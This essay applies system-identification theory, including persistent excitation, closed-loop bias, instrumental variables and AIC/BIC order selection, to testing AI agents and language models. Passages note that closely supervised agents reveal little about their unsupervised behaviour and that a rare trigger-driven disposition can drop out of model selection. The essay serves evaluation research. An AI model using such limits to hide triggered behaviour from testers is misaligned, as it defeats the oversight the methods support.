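*A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* (2025) proves that the lemma's condition, persistent excitation of the right order, is necessary as well as sufficient when a tester fixes the inputs in advance and wants them to work on every controllable system. There are two ways to use fewer steps, and each means giving up either fixing the inputs in advance or having them work on every controllable system.

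One way to shorten the experiment is to choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs. *Beyond Persistent Excitation* (2021) shows that n + (m + 1)L − 1 steps are then enough. This shortens the experiment by mn steps, from 19 to 15 in the example above. *The shortest experiment for linear system identification* (Camlibel, van Waarde and Rapisarda, 2024) gives a method of this kind that makes the experiment as short as possible.

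The other option is to accept rare failures. Yang and Lee show that, for systems with one input and one output, an input of order L is enough for almost all systems and almost all starting states. In the example, three sine waves would be enough instead of the five the lemma requires, and 15 steps are again enough. The failures occur at special starting states, such as the state the system would be in if the same input had always been running. The extra information comes from the system settling at the start of the record. In a stable system this effect dies away, so noise can easily hide it.

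Both approaches concern the choice of inputs. Camlibel and Rapisarda (2024), in *Beyond the fundamental lemma*, ask when an existing record determines the system, apart from the choice of coordinates. Let m be the number of inputs, ℓ the best available upper bound on the lag, and n the smallest number of states that can explain the record. It is necessary and sufficient that the record has at least ℓ + (ℓ + 1)m + n steps and that its windows of ℓ + 1 steps include (ℓ + 1)m + n independent ones. Their example is a system with two inputs, two outputs, three states and a lag of 2. An investigator who knows only that the lag and the number of states are at most 4 needs 14 steps of their record, while the fundamental lemma would require 23. If the investigator knows that the lag is at most 2, 11 steps are enough.

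All of these results require a prior bound on the system's size. The order of excitation that suffices in the lemma depends on n, and the later conditions require upper bounds on the lag or the number of states. Data can't supply such a bound. In Camlibel and Rapisarda's example, a two-state model fits the first five steps perfectly, but the sixth step refutes it. Only the assumption that the system has at most four states guarantees that a later step won't refute the three-state model too.

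If the dosing agent's rule had one more term, 0.2 u(t−50), and all the readings before the record were 0, its first fifty doses would be the same as without that term, however the tester varied the readings. To rule out such a term, the tester must run a longer test or know something about how the agent works. A language model with a context window of 100,000 tokens and no other memory has a bound on its lag, but that bound is far too large for a short test to be enough.

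Many questions can be answered without identifying the whole system. In *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) consider the set of all systems in the model class that could have produced the data. The data establish a property if every system in that set has it. The constant reading of 1 leaves infinitely many possible pairs of weights, but every pair adds up to 0.9, so the data establish that a steady reading of 20 leads to a dose of 18. Whether they also establish a safe maximum dose depends on the model class. If the weights can be negative, weights of 2 and −1.1 fit the data, and an agent with those weights would give 100 units if the reading jumped from 0 to 50. If we know that neither weight is negative, we can prove the earlier limit of 45 units for readings up to 50 without learning either weight.

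### When the rank is high enough but the signal is weak

An experiment can satisfy the rank condition and still be nearly useless when there is noise, because a tiny change in the inputs can raise the matrix's rank from 1 to 2. Readings of 10, 10 and 10.1 have order 2, and without noise the doses 9 and 9.06 give the correct weights, 0.6 and 0.3. But if the last dose is off by 0.1, the estimates become 1.6 and −0.7. With readings of 10, 10 and 20, which also have order 2, the same error gives 0.61 and 0.29.

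In *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications*, Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues (2022) therefore measure the amount of excitation in each direction, using sums of squares. In the dosing example, the direction that separates the two weights is the difference between the present and previous readings. The squared differences sum to 0.1² = 0.01 in the first experiment and 10² = 100 in the second. That is a ratio of 10,000, so the errors in the estimates differ by its square root, a factor of 100. Berberich and colleagues also show that the system affects how much excitation each direction receives, because directions that inputs can easily reach receive more.

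Some states are very hard to reach, even in a controllable system where a suitable input would satisfy the fundamental lemma. Suppose the input to such a system affects one state, which affects a second, which affects a third, and each of the three links passes on a tenth of the signal. An input of 1 then produces a response of 0.001 at the end of the chain. If each measurement contains noise of size 1, the average of N measurements has a typical error of 1/√N. It takes a million measurements to reduce this error to the size of the response, and a hundred million to measure the response to within ten per cent.

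Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, prove that no clever method of analysis can avoid this cost. They consider stable or nearly stable linear systems with Gaussian noise and inputs of limited energy, and they assume that the investigator observes every state directly. If links can be arbitrarily weak, no finite number of samples is enough for every controllable system. They then exclude systems that a very small change would make uncontrollable. Even so, for some required accuracy ε and failure probability δ, any method needs at least

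N ≥ (4ⁿ⁻³ / 3ε²) log(1/δ)

samples for the worst system with n states. Each additional state multiplies this bound by four, so ten more states multiply it by about a million.

This result depends on the limit on input energy. An input of 1,000 would produce a response of 1 at the end of our chain, which a few measurements would reveal. Tsiamis and Pappas describe a choice between exponentially many samples and exponentially large inputs. Large inputs are often impossible, and if the agent is nonlinear, a huge input tests its behaviour in a different region.

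Adding inputs closer to the remote states can reduce the number of samples needed to identify a system. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that this number grows at most exponentially with the distance from the inputs to the most remote state, so a system whose states are all near an input can be identified from relatively few samples even if it has many states. In their simulations of a chain of states with an input at one end, the number of samples grew exponentially with the chain's length. The growth was still exponential with a second input halfway along, but only polynomial when every second state had its own input.

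Evaluators of language models can often do something similar. Suppose an assistant summarises its conversation three times before it acts, losing most details each time. The evaluator can write one of those details into the last summary to see how the assistant would act on it, but this doesn't show how often the detail would have reached that summary on its own.

Some questions don't require full identification, and controlling a system is sometimes easier than identifying it. But Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) show in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* that learning to stabilise a system with fewer inputs than states can also take exponentially many samples.

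### Nonlinear agents

Scaling a linear system's input scales its response by the same factor, and its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each. The fundamental lemma relies on both properties. If a system lacks them, how varied the test inputs must be depends on what else the tester can assume about it.

One useful assumption is that the system's equations are analytic. A function is analytic if a power series describes it around every point, as with polynomials, sines and exponentials. Its behaviour in any small region then determines its behaviour everywhere. Sontag proves in *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* that if an analytic system has r unknown parameters, almost any choice of 2r + 1 experiments will distinguish every pair of parameter values that any experiment could distinguish. Sarangi and colleagues'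 theorem for smooth neural networks has the same form.

The number 2r + 1 comes from counting dimensions. A pair of parameter values consists of 2r numbers. Each experiment on which the two values give the same output imposes one equation on the pair and the experiment. With 2r + 1 experiments, there are more equations than numbers in the pair, so a distinguishable pair can agree on all the experiments only if the tester's choice of experiments falls in an exceptional set that has zero probability. Some systems need all 2r + 1. If the tester already knows roughly what the parameters are, r well-chosen experiments are usually enough.

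Sontag's example is a model of a gene whose product affects its own production. It has five unknowns, so eleven measurements of the RNA level at random times reveal everything that such measurements can. They can't always reveal all five values, and measuring at more times wouldn't help, because many combinations of values keep the RNA level constant at 1. If the experimenter can also add a chosen amount of a substance that neutralises the gene's product, every combination becomes distinguishable, and eleven random experiments determine all five unknowns.

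The theorem fails for functions that are smooth but not analytic. Sontag gives an example whose only parameter is a threshold. The output is zero until the input passes the threshold, and then rises smoothly. In any finite set of tests, all thresholds above the largest input tested produce the same results.

Whether random inputs are good enough for nonlinear systems that change over time depends on the functions that make up the system. *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies systems built from known nonlinear functions with unknown weights. Random inputs recover the weights if the functions are analytic, the system is stable around its starting point, and the noise is bounded. They can fail if the functions consist of straight pieces, as ReLU units do. For example, if a dosing agent has an extra term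 that is zero for readings below 100, tests with readings below 50 give no information about that term's weight.

Many language models use only analytic functions, but Sontag's theorem is still little help in testing them. It requires exact measurements, two billion and one of them for a model with a billion parameters. It also holds for almost all inputs from a continuous range, but the prompts people can type are isolated points in the space of numbers the network could process, so they could all be exceptions.

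At the other extreme, if the tester assumes nothing about how responses to different inputs are related, the agent's answers to tested prompts imply nothing about its answers to other prompts. The tester can then learn the policy only by trying every input. This is infeasible even for very short prompts, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts.

Real language models fall between these extremes. They usually respond similarly to similar requests; otherwise they would be unusable. But no one has used this regularity to define a model class that is known to contain the language model being tested and is narrow enough for a few test inputs to suffice.

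### What adaptive testing can gain

Testing takes time and resources, so a tester may want to choose each test in light of the earlier results. How much this helps depends on what the tester already knows. In *High Effort, Low Gain*, Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025) analyse this for a restricted setting. The system is linear with Gaussian noise, the tester observes its full state, the inputs have limited average power, and the tester has a finite list of candidate systems that includes the true one.

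For each wrong candidate, they calculate how far its predictions would diverge from the truth under any sequence of inputs. Random inputs achieve the average divergence over all directions, so careful design can help only to the extent that the largest divergence possible at the same power exceeds that average.

The simplest example has two candidates, which differ only in whether one state affects another with strength 0.1 or 0.2. The system has a single input, and all sequences of the same power separate the candidates equally well, so random inputs are already optimal. Suppose the system also has nine other inputs, which affect only parts that the tester already understands. Random testing puts nine tenths of its power into those inputs, so putting all the power into the informative one makes the test ten times as effective.

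Their simulations show the same contrast. With four candidates that differed in a few specific ways, designed inputs identified the true system much faster than random ones. With twenty alternatives whose parameters were scattered at random around the true values, the advantage was much smaller. Even a designer who knew the true system could not have gained much, because the uncertainty lay in all directions of the parameter space.

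These limits apply to linear systems, and adaptive testing can help much more with some nonlinear ones. Suppose an agent refuses whenever some score exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1,024. A tester who tries the midpoint, and then keeps trying the midpoint of whichever half remains, needs ten tests to locate the threshold to within 1. A tester who fixed all the tests in advance would need 1,023. This works only because each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. If the agent instead reacts to one exact phrase, each failed guess rules out very little.

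### Benchmarks made of similar prompts

A benchmark of near-identical prompts is close to a constant input. In the dosing example, suppose one tester draws readings at random between 9.9 and 10.1, and another draws them between 0 and 20. The second tester's readings vary a hundred times as much, so the first tester needs ten thousand times as many doses to estimate the difference between the two weights equally well. But the first tester quickly gets a very precise estimate of the sum of the weights, and might take that precision as a sign that the test was thorough. The error bar on a benchmark score can mislead in the same way, because it shrinks as the number of prompts grows, even if they are all of one kind.

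The two agents described earlier refuse the same hundred harmful requests, one because it detects harm and the other because it matches a list of words. Suppose an agent's tendency to refuse is b₀ × (1 if the request is harmful) + b₁ × (1 if it contains a listed word). If all hundred requests are harmful and contain listed words, the input matrix has a hundred rows of (1, 1) and rank 1, so we can determine only the sum b₀ + b₁. Adding a single harmful request without any listed words adds the row (1, 0) and raises the rank to 2. If we can measure the tendency precisely, say from refusal rates over many runs, we learn more about why the agent refuses from that one request than from another thousand of the first kind.

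This calculation assumes that the two features contribute separately. An agent might instead refuse only when both are present, and we would have to test all four combinations to allow for every rule in which the features interact. With twenty yes-or-no features, a rule that adds up their separate contributions has 21 unknowns, including a constant, and 21 well-chosen prompts can determine them. Determining an unrestricted rule for the same features requires testing all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

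It also assumes that the tester has listed the features that matter to the agent. Prompts that look nearly identical to a person may differ in a way that changes the agent's response. Even prompts on a hundred subjects may share a feature that nobody thought to vary. If every request in the benchmark is in English, for instance, the tester cannot tell from the results how much the agent's refusals depend on the language.

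## Agents observed while their actions shape what they see

Much of the evidence about deployed agents comes from logs of their work, in which no experimenter chose the inputs. A coding agent reads error messages that its edits caused, and a chatbot answers users who are reacting to its last reply. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the agent's actions influence its later inputs. An analyst who treats such a log like the record of a designed experiment can infer the wrong policy, even with unlimited data and varied inputs.

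### Regression inside a loop

Take a dosing agent with a simpler rule than before, and suppose we have only daily averages. Let u be the distance of the day's reading from its usual level, and a the distance of the day's dose from its usual level:

a = 0.5u + v
u = −2a + d

The first equation is the agent's policy, where v is random variation in its dosing. The second describes the patient. Each extra unit of the drug lowers the reading by 2, and d covers meals, exercise and any other outside influence on the reading. The variables v and d are independent and average zero, with variances 1 and D.

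To estimate the agent's gain, which is really 0.5, an analyst would normally use regression, dividing the covariance of a and u (the average of their product) by the variance of u. We can work out what that gives:

1. Substitute the first equation into the second. This gives u = −u − 2v + d, so u = d/2 − v.
2. Put that back into the first equation, which gives a = d/4 + v/2.
3. Since d and v are independent, the variance of u is D/4 + 1 and the covariance of a and u is D/8 − 1/2.
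4. Divide the covariance by the variance and multiply top and bottom by 4. The estimate is (0.5D − 2)/(4 + D).

If D = 100, the estimate is 0.46, which is nearly right. If D = 4, the estimate is 0, and the analyst would conclude that the agent ignores blood sugar. If D = 0, it is −0.5, as if the agent gave less of the drug when blood sugar was high.

The trouble is that v affects u. On a day when v = 1 and d = 0, the dose is 0.5 above its usual level and the reading is 1 below, so a high dose goes with a low reading, but only because the dose lowered it. The estimate can also be written as

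(D × 0.5 + 4 × (−0.5)) / (D + 4)

which is a weighted average of the agent's gain and −0.5. The second number belongs to the patient: it is what we get by solving u = −2a for a. With no outside disturbance, the analyst recovers the inverse of the environment and learns nothing about the policy.

Control engineers have known this for decades. They are usually trying to identify a plant in a loop closed by a controller; here, the agent corresponds to the plant and the environment to the controller. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, warn that correlation and spectral methods return the inverse of the feedback when applied directly to closed-loop records. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives how the estimate approaches that inverse as the noise grows relative to the outside signal.

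### When timing helps

Real environments take time to respond, and this delay can make the regression estimate correct. Suppose the reading depends on the previous dose, u(t) = −a(t−1), with no outside disturbance. If v(t) is fresh noise at every step, it can't have affected u(t), which the previous dose had already determined. Regression then gives the correct value, 0.5.

But suppose the agent's variation persists, so that v keeps 0.8 of its value from one step to the next and adds new noise. The current reading depends on the previous v, which is now correlated with the current one, so regression gives −0.5 again.

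One answer is to model the noise along with the policy. Engineers call this the direct approach because it otherwise ignores the feedback. With enough data, it gives correct answers if the inputs vary enough and the model class contains both the true system and the true noise. In a closed-loop dataset of 10,000 measurements from Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), a model with the right number of coefficients but no noise model comes out very different from the true system. Adding a suitable noise model brings it very close. Spectral analysis of the same data produces a spurious peak with a narrow confidence band.

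Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, point out that real disturbances are often too complex to model precisely. This is probably true for language models too, because whatever the recorded inputs don't explain counts as noise. That noise can be persistent, as when a model happens to form a plan early in a conversation and then keeps to it.

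Even with a correct noise model, the agent's policy can remain ambiguous. In the example with persistence 0.8, an agent with a gain of −0.8 and noise persistence of −0.5 would produce records with exactly the same statistics as the real agent's, so telling the two apart requires a change to the experiment.

### Separating the agent from its environment

In the daily-averages example, the analyst could also record d. The covariance of a and d is D/4, and the covariance of u and d is D/2, so the first divided by the second is exactly 0.5 for any D above zero. This works because d is independent of v and reaches the dose only through the reading. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument, and the method needs no model of the noise.

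If nobody recorded the meals, a tester can add a random outside signal r to the reading and use r as the instrument. The Linköping exercise does this in two stages, first estimating how r affects the input, then fitting the system using only the part of the input predicted from r.

Indirect methods fit a model to the whole loop, then use knowledge of the environment to work out the agent's policy. Here a unit of r raises the dose by 0.25. Because the drug lowers the reading by 2 per unit, an agent with gain G would raise the dose by G/(1 + 2G), so G is 0.5. An analyst who thought the drug lowered the reading by only 1 per unit would solve G/(1 + G) = 0.25 and get 0.33. Such mistakes matter less to evaluators who build a simulated environment, since they know it exactly. Forssell and Ljung's *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) shows that most standard methods correspond to different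 ways of parameterizing the system and its noise.

*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) extends the indirect approach to neural networks. The method searches only among systems that the known controller would keep stable, since the real system was stable during the recording. It identified unstable systems on which models without this constraint diverged, and it beat direct methods when the probing was weak. But the paper proves convergence to the true system only in the linear case.

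Another remedy is to switch between environments. Suppose the agent's dose also depends on its own last dose:

a(t) = p a(t−1) + b u(t) + v(t)

with p = 0.2, b = 0.5 and fresh noise. If the environment is u(t) = −a(t−1), then a(t) = (p − b) a(t−1) + v(t), and the record determines only p − b = −0.3. An agent with p = −0.3 and b = 0 fits just as well, and that agent ignores its input completely. Knowing the environment exactly is no help here. But if we halve the environment's response, so that u(t) = −0.5a(t−1), the new record gives p − 0.5b = −0.05. The two equations together give b = 0.5 and p = 0.2. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that for a linear system with one input and one output, two suitably different feedback rules are enough.

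Sometimes neither step is needed because the rest of the loop is complicated enough. If the environment responds after two time steps instead of one, then a(t) = p a(t−1) − b a(t−2) + v(t), and we can estimate p and b separately because they multiply different past doses. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for a standard class of linear models. No probing is needed if the controller's order or delay is high enough relative to the system's order. Otherwise, a bounded probing signal that is persistently exciting of high enough order always suffices.

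That condition depends on the agent's true order, which the tester may not know. If the agent also used its dose from two steps back, the longer delay would no longer distinguish all the candidate agents. Gustavsson and colleagues stress that nobody can check this from the data afterwards. The agent that ignores its input predicts fresh data from the same loop as well as the true one does, so it would pass validation on held-out records, and the difference would appear only when the environment changed.

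The rank problem from designed experiments also arises under feedback. Cao and Wang (2025), in *Informativity Conditions for Multiple Signals*, show that when a fixed feedback rule computes every input from the system's state, the data matrix can't reach the rank that the fundamental lemma requires. They also show how to combine several records that aren't varied enough individually into a set that is.

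Evaluators can often break the feedback loop because they can write a language model's entire input. If they choose u independently of v, ordinary regression gives 0.5. However, an invented history may contain replies that the model would never have written, and the model's response to them may be poor evidence of how it would behave in the conversations it would really get into. Breaking the loop is also impossible for an agent that is already serving real users, though small probes may still be acceptable. Hu and colleagues choose each probe based on the earlier results and keep the resulting disturbance within limits that the user sets.

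### The price of a well-behaved loop

Instruments remove the bias but can leave a lot of noise. With N daily records, the typical error of the instrumental estimate is about 2/√(ND). For a hundred records, the error is about 0.1 when D = 4 but about 1 when D = 0.04, which is too large for measuring a gain of 0.5.

Stronger feedback makes this worse. In the original loop, half of each outside disturbance reaches the reading and the patient's response cancels the rest. If the patient responded nine times as strongly, u = −18a + d, only a tenth would reach the reading. The error would be five times as large, and matching the original accuracy would take 25 times as many records. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, confirm the general pattern that estimates are poor at the frequencies where control works well. An AI agent whose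 supervisor promptly corrects every deviation may behave very well but leave little evidence of what it would do unsupervised.

They also point out that these estimators are ratios, and noise can bring the denominator close to zero. The estimators' variance can therefore be infinite in a finite sample, even when they converge to the right answer with more data. Taking a geometric average over two or more experiments generally fixes this.

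But feedback can help when the system's output has to stay within limits during the experiment, because it can reduce the variation caused by noise and leave more room for probing. Gustavsson and colleagues studied a first-order system with a limit on the variance of its output, and found that experiments without feedback can match the best ones with it only in degenerate cases. Their rule of thumb is to reduce the output's variance as far as possible with a good controller, then add a probing signal until the variance reaches the limit.

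When several agents interact, an unrecorded influence can mislead an analyst in more ways. Van den Hof, Dankers and Weerts (2017), in *Identification in Dynamic Networks*, call an unmeasured variable confounding if it affects both the output and at least one of the inputs in the model, by routes that bypass the recorded signals. For example, trading agent B may seem to copy agent A because both read the same news. An analyst can add the news to the model as an input, or use an outside signal that changes A's trades as an instrument. The signal must reach B only through A's trades, which is hard to guarantee with text. If a tester rewords a message to change A's behaviour and B reads it too, the rewording is no longer a valid instrument.

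### Pilots who adjust to the aircraft

So far we have assumed that the agent's policy stays the same in every environment. Human pilots change theirs to suit the environment, which made it difficult for engineers to describe them in equations. McRuer, Graham and colleagues (1965), in *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems*, attributed this difficulty to the "enormously adaptive nature of the human pilot".

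In their tracking task, the pilot saw only the error between a moving target and the vehicle, and moved a stick to keep that error at zero. The target's motion was a sum of sine waves, which looks random to the person tracking it. The researchers varied both the vehicle's dynamics and the target's motion. Because the sine waves came from outside the loop, they could serve as an instrumental variable. Comparing the stick and the error at exactly those frequencies separates the pilot's response from the pilot's noise.

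The pilot's response turned out to depend on the vehicle, but the combination of pilot and vehicle hardly did. McRuer's crossover model describes it. Write H for the pilot's response and V for the vehicle's. In the form given in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), the model is

H(s) V(s) ≈ ω_c e^(−τs) / s

Dividing by s accumulates a signal over time, multiplying by s takes its rate of change, and e^(−τs) delays it by τ seconds. The crossover frequency ω_c is the frequency at which the loop neither amplifies nor weakens a signal, and it measures how strongly the pair corrects an error. The model fits well around ω_c, the region that matters most for stability, but it isn't meant for frequencies far from it. Both ω_c and τ vary somewhat with the vehicle and the target.

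Dividing both sides by V gives the pilot's policy, which takes a different form for each kind of vehicle:

- If the stick sets the vehicle's speed, V = K/s, and the pilot moves the stick in proportion to the error.
- If the stick sets the acceleration, V = K/s², and the pilot responds to how fast the error is changing.
- If the stick sets the position, V = K, and the pilot keeps moving the stick for as long as the error lasts.

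A model fitted on one vehicle can therefore fail badly on another. If ω_c = 3 per second and τ = 0.3 seconds, the pilot multiplies the error by 3 on a vehicle with V = 1/s. On a more sensitive vehicle with V = 4/s, the crossover model predicts that the pilot will multiply it by 0.75, which keeps the loop's strength at 3. An analyst who kept the old multiplier of 3 would predict a strength of 12. A loop of this form is unstable when its strength times the delay exceeds π/2 ≈ 1.57. Here the product is 12 × 0.3 = 3.6, so the analyst would predict growing oscillations and loss of control, when a real pilot would adjust and fly normally.

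Switching environments also fails as a remedy when the agent adapts in this way. If the earlier agent, with p = 0.2 and b = 0.5, behaves like a pilot, it doubles b to 1 when we halve the environment's response. The second record then gives 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3, the same as the first. An analyst who assumes that b stayed fixed will solve the two equations, get b = 0, and wrongly conclude that the agent ignores its input. The records match because the agent's change in b exactly offset the change in the environment.

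A probing signal in each environment would have revealed both values of b. But a tester who varies only the inputs, in a single environment, will get a policy that is accurate only for that environment. To predict what an adaptive agent does elsewhere, the tester also has to vary the environment and look for a rule, like McRuer's, that connects the results.

### Copying an expert from recordings

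Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. The learner has to infer the expert's policy from closed-loop data, usually without probing.

Suppose a driver brakes for ten steps out of every hundred, in one continuous stretch. A learner that sees the previous action can repeat it. This rule is wrong only when the braking starts and when it stops, so it is right 98 per cent of the time on recorded data. But a car that follows this rule will never start braking. Held-out recordings don't expose the flaw, because the previous action they give the learner at every step is the driver's correct one.

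In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine illustrated this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the light may treat it as the cause of braking, when it is a result. When they let imitators see the previous action in several simulated control tasks and Atari games, the imitators performed worse. To fix this, they trained a policy that could work with any subset of the input features as its causes, and then chose the subset by asking the expert a few questions or by letting the policy act and measuring its reward.

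Jonathan Spencer and colleagues objected in 2021 that much of this is not a failure of causal inference. They argued that a learner that sees everything the expert saw can in principle learn the right policy from the recordings, but fails because the recordings contain too few of the situations that its own mistakes lead to. By this account, the inputs in the braking example are not varied enough, and demonstrations of how to recover from mistakes would fix the problem.

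More recordings of the same kind don't help when something unrecorded affects both the expert's actions and the later inputs, as v does in the dosing loop. In 2022, Gokul Swamy and colleagues adapted instrumental variables to imitation learning to address this problem. Suppose gusts of wind disturb a drone pilot's controls for several steps at a time. A gust alters the current recorded action and also altered the earlier actions that led to the present state, so states and actions are correlated for reasons unrelated to the pilot's policy. States from before the gust began are unaffected by it but still help predict the present state. Swamy and colleagues used these earlier states as instruments to recover the policy without consulting the expert again. The method needs an upper limit on how long the disturbances last, and if that limit is long, the states old enough to use are weak instruments.

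Daqian Shao, Thomas Kleine Buening and Marta Kwiatkowska generalized this in 2025 to experts who also see things that the learner does not. They again used earlier parts of the trajectory as instruments, and learned a policy that depends on the history, because the history contains information about what the expert saw. The method relies on the disturbance having died out by the time it assumes, and as with d in the dosing loop, this can't be fully checked from the recordings.

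### Agents that learn during the test

An agent may also change because of what happens during the test. Whether this counts as a change in its policy depends on what we count as part of the agent. A language model with fixed weights may improve over a long conversation without its policy changing, because the policy already covers every possible history, including that conversation. A fresh copy still behaves as the original did at the start. The policy does change if training continues during deployment, and notes kept between sessions can have a similar effect.

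If an agent changes during testing, older data become a less accurate guide to its present behaviour. Suppose each test measures the agent's gain with a typical error of 0.1, and the gain rises by 0.001 from one test to the next. Averaging the last N tests reduces the noise to 0.1/√N, but the average lags behind the present gain by about 0.001 × (N − 1)/2. The total error is smallest, at about 0.023, when N is about 27. With 1,000 tests, the noise falls to 0.003, but the lag is 0.5. If the gain changed ten times as fast, the best N would be about six, and the error would roughly double.

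A tester who knows how the agent changes can use more of the old data. *Closed-Loop Identification of Periodically Time-Varying Systems via Cyclic Reformulation* (2026) shows how to identify a linear system under feedback when its parameters repeat in a cycle, though, as usual, only up to a choice of coordinates for the state. In *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, Jackson fixed the form of the pilot's loop as a gain, an integration and a delay, and tracked the parameters continuously.

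Physical knowledge can help identify a change even when the feedback loop hides it. In a heat exchanger, deposits gradually reduce the flow of heat, and the controller compensates by raising the temperature of the hot stream. Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* that the changing heat transfer coefficient is still identifiable without any probing, although the complete system is not. They assume known equations of heat flow, known values for all the other constants in them, and a proportional controller with an unknown gain. There are no such equations for how a language model's behaviour changes with further training.

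An agent that learns can change each time it is tested. If a tester gives it the same problem twice, the second answer may differ because of the first, so repeating a test no longer just averages out noise. The tester can avoid this by saving the agent's state, including its weights and notes, and running each test on a new copy. All the earlier methods then apply, but the result describes the agent as it was when saved. If the agent's gain keeps rising by 0.001 per interaction, the estimate will be wrong by 0.1 after a hundred interactions.

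The tester can also use the copies to study how the agent learns, by giving each copy a different sequence of experiences and then the same test. This treats the learning rule as part of a larger policy whose inputs are whole sequences of experience. There are far more such sequences than single prompts, and each trial takes as long as the learning does.

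## How much internal memory the data support

The methods described so far assume a limit on how much the agent remembers. A record of the agent's behaviour can show how much memory a model needs to explain that record, but it cannot prove that the limit holds. In engineering, a model's order is the number of states it has, or the number of earlier inputs or outputs it uses.

Goodness of fit alone can't establish how many past readings a dosing rule uses, because adding a past reading to the model never makes the best fit worse. For example, the memoryless rule a(t) = b₀ u(t) is a special case of a(t) = b₀ u(t) + b₁ u(t−1), with b₁ = 0, so the best fit with two weights is at least as good as the best fit with one. With noisy doses it is almost always better, because the noise will correlate slightly with the previous reading by chance. In *Model Selection Techniques*, Ding, Tarokh and Yang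 (2018) simulated series in which each value depended on the three before it, then fitted models that used between 1 and 15 earlier values. The error on the fitted data fell with every value they added, but the error on fresh data was smallest with three.

### A penalty for each parameter

Two standard criteria correct for this by adding a penalty. Hirotugu Akaike published the Akaike information criterion (AIC) in 1974, and Gideon Schwarz published the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in 1978. Suppose there are N observations with Gaussian noise, and a model with k parameters leaves a mean squared error of s². Then

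AIC = N ln s² + 2k
BIC = N ln s² + k ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. The tester calculates one of these for every candidate and chooses the model with the lowest value. Apart from a constant, N ln s² is −2 times the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the record.

Here are the results for 200 observations and models of orders 1 to 4, with one parameter per order:

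| Order | s² | 200 ln s² | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −138.6 | −136.6 | −133.3 |
| 2 | 0.400 | −183.3 | −179.3 | −172.7 |
| 3 | 0.394 | −186.3 | −180.3 | −170.4 |
| 4 | 0.393 | −186.8 | −178.8 | −165.6 |

AIC is lowest at order 3 and BIC at order 2. The third parameter improves the fit by 3.0, which is more than AIC's penalty of 2 but less than BIC's penalty of ln 200 ≈ 5.3. The fourth improves it by 0.5, which is less than either penalty.

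The penalties differ because the criteria have different aims. AIC estimates each model's prediction error on fresh data. Its penalty of 2k is almost exactly N times the logarithm of (1 + k/N)/(1 − k/N), the factor in Ljung's formula for that error. With N = 200 observations and k = 3 parameters, both are 6.0.

BIC approximates how probable each model is, given the data. Suppose that all values of a weight between −1 and 1 are equally plausible in advance. Only values within a range whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N will fit the data well. Including the weight therefore multiplies the model's likelihood, averaged over all the values the weight can take, by a factor proportional to 1/√N. This adds a penalty of ln N on the scale of −2 times the log-likelihood.

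The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows that Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, which is based on data compression, leads to the same penalty. The record can be sent as a model's weights followed by the model's errors. Each weight takes about ½ log₂ N bits, because digits finer than 1/√N would only describe noise. With 200 observations, the third parameter adds 3.8 bits but shortens the description of the errors by only 2.2 bits, so the shortest complete message uses order 2, in agreement with BIC.

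If the true value of an extra parameter is zero, fitting it still lowers N ln s² by about 1 on average. The reduction exceeds AIC's penalty about 16 per cent of the time, however much data there is. It exceeds BIC's penalty about 2 per cent of the time with 200 observations and 0.2 per cent of the time with 10,000. BIC is therefore consistent, meaning that if one of the candidates has the true order, the probability of choosing it approaches 1 as the data grow. But *A Prediction Divergence Criterion for Model Selection* (2015) notes that with limited data, consistent criteria may choose models that are too small and so predict worse.

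Sometimes no model of finite order is correct. Ding and colleagues also simulated a series in which each value was a new random number minus 0.8 times the previous random number. Predicting this series from its own past takes every earlier value, with weights that shrink by a fifth at each step, so the best order in their experiment kept rising with the amount of data. AIC has the better guarantee in such cases because its prediction error approaches the lowest that any candidate can achieve, while BIC has that guarantee when the true order is finite. Either may do better in a given finite sample, according to *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (2008).

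The same series requires memory of only one number, the previous random number. A model built from states would have order 1, while the order of a model built from lags grows without limit. The order that the data support therefore depends on the model class as well as the agent.

Ding and colleagues warn that a model chosen for prediction may have been selected over several close competitors by chance. This matters little if the tester only wants predictions, but it makes the model an unreliable guide to the mechanism. In the table, AIC differs by only 1.0 between orders 2 and 3, which is weak evidence that the agent has a third memory.

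### Why rare dispositions drop out

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 trials, and one of them contains a trigger that makes the agent take an odd action. A model without the trigger gives that action a probability of 0.05 on every trial. A model with one extra parameter for the trigger input gives it a probability close to 1 on that trial. The extra parameter makes the record about 20 times as likely, so the log-likelihood rises by ln 20 ≈ 3. This lowers BIC by about 6, but the penalty for the parameter raises it by ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2, so the model without the trigger has the lower, and therefore better, BIC.

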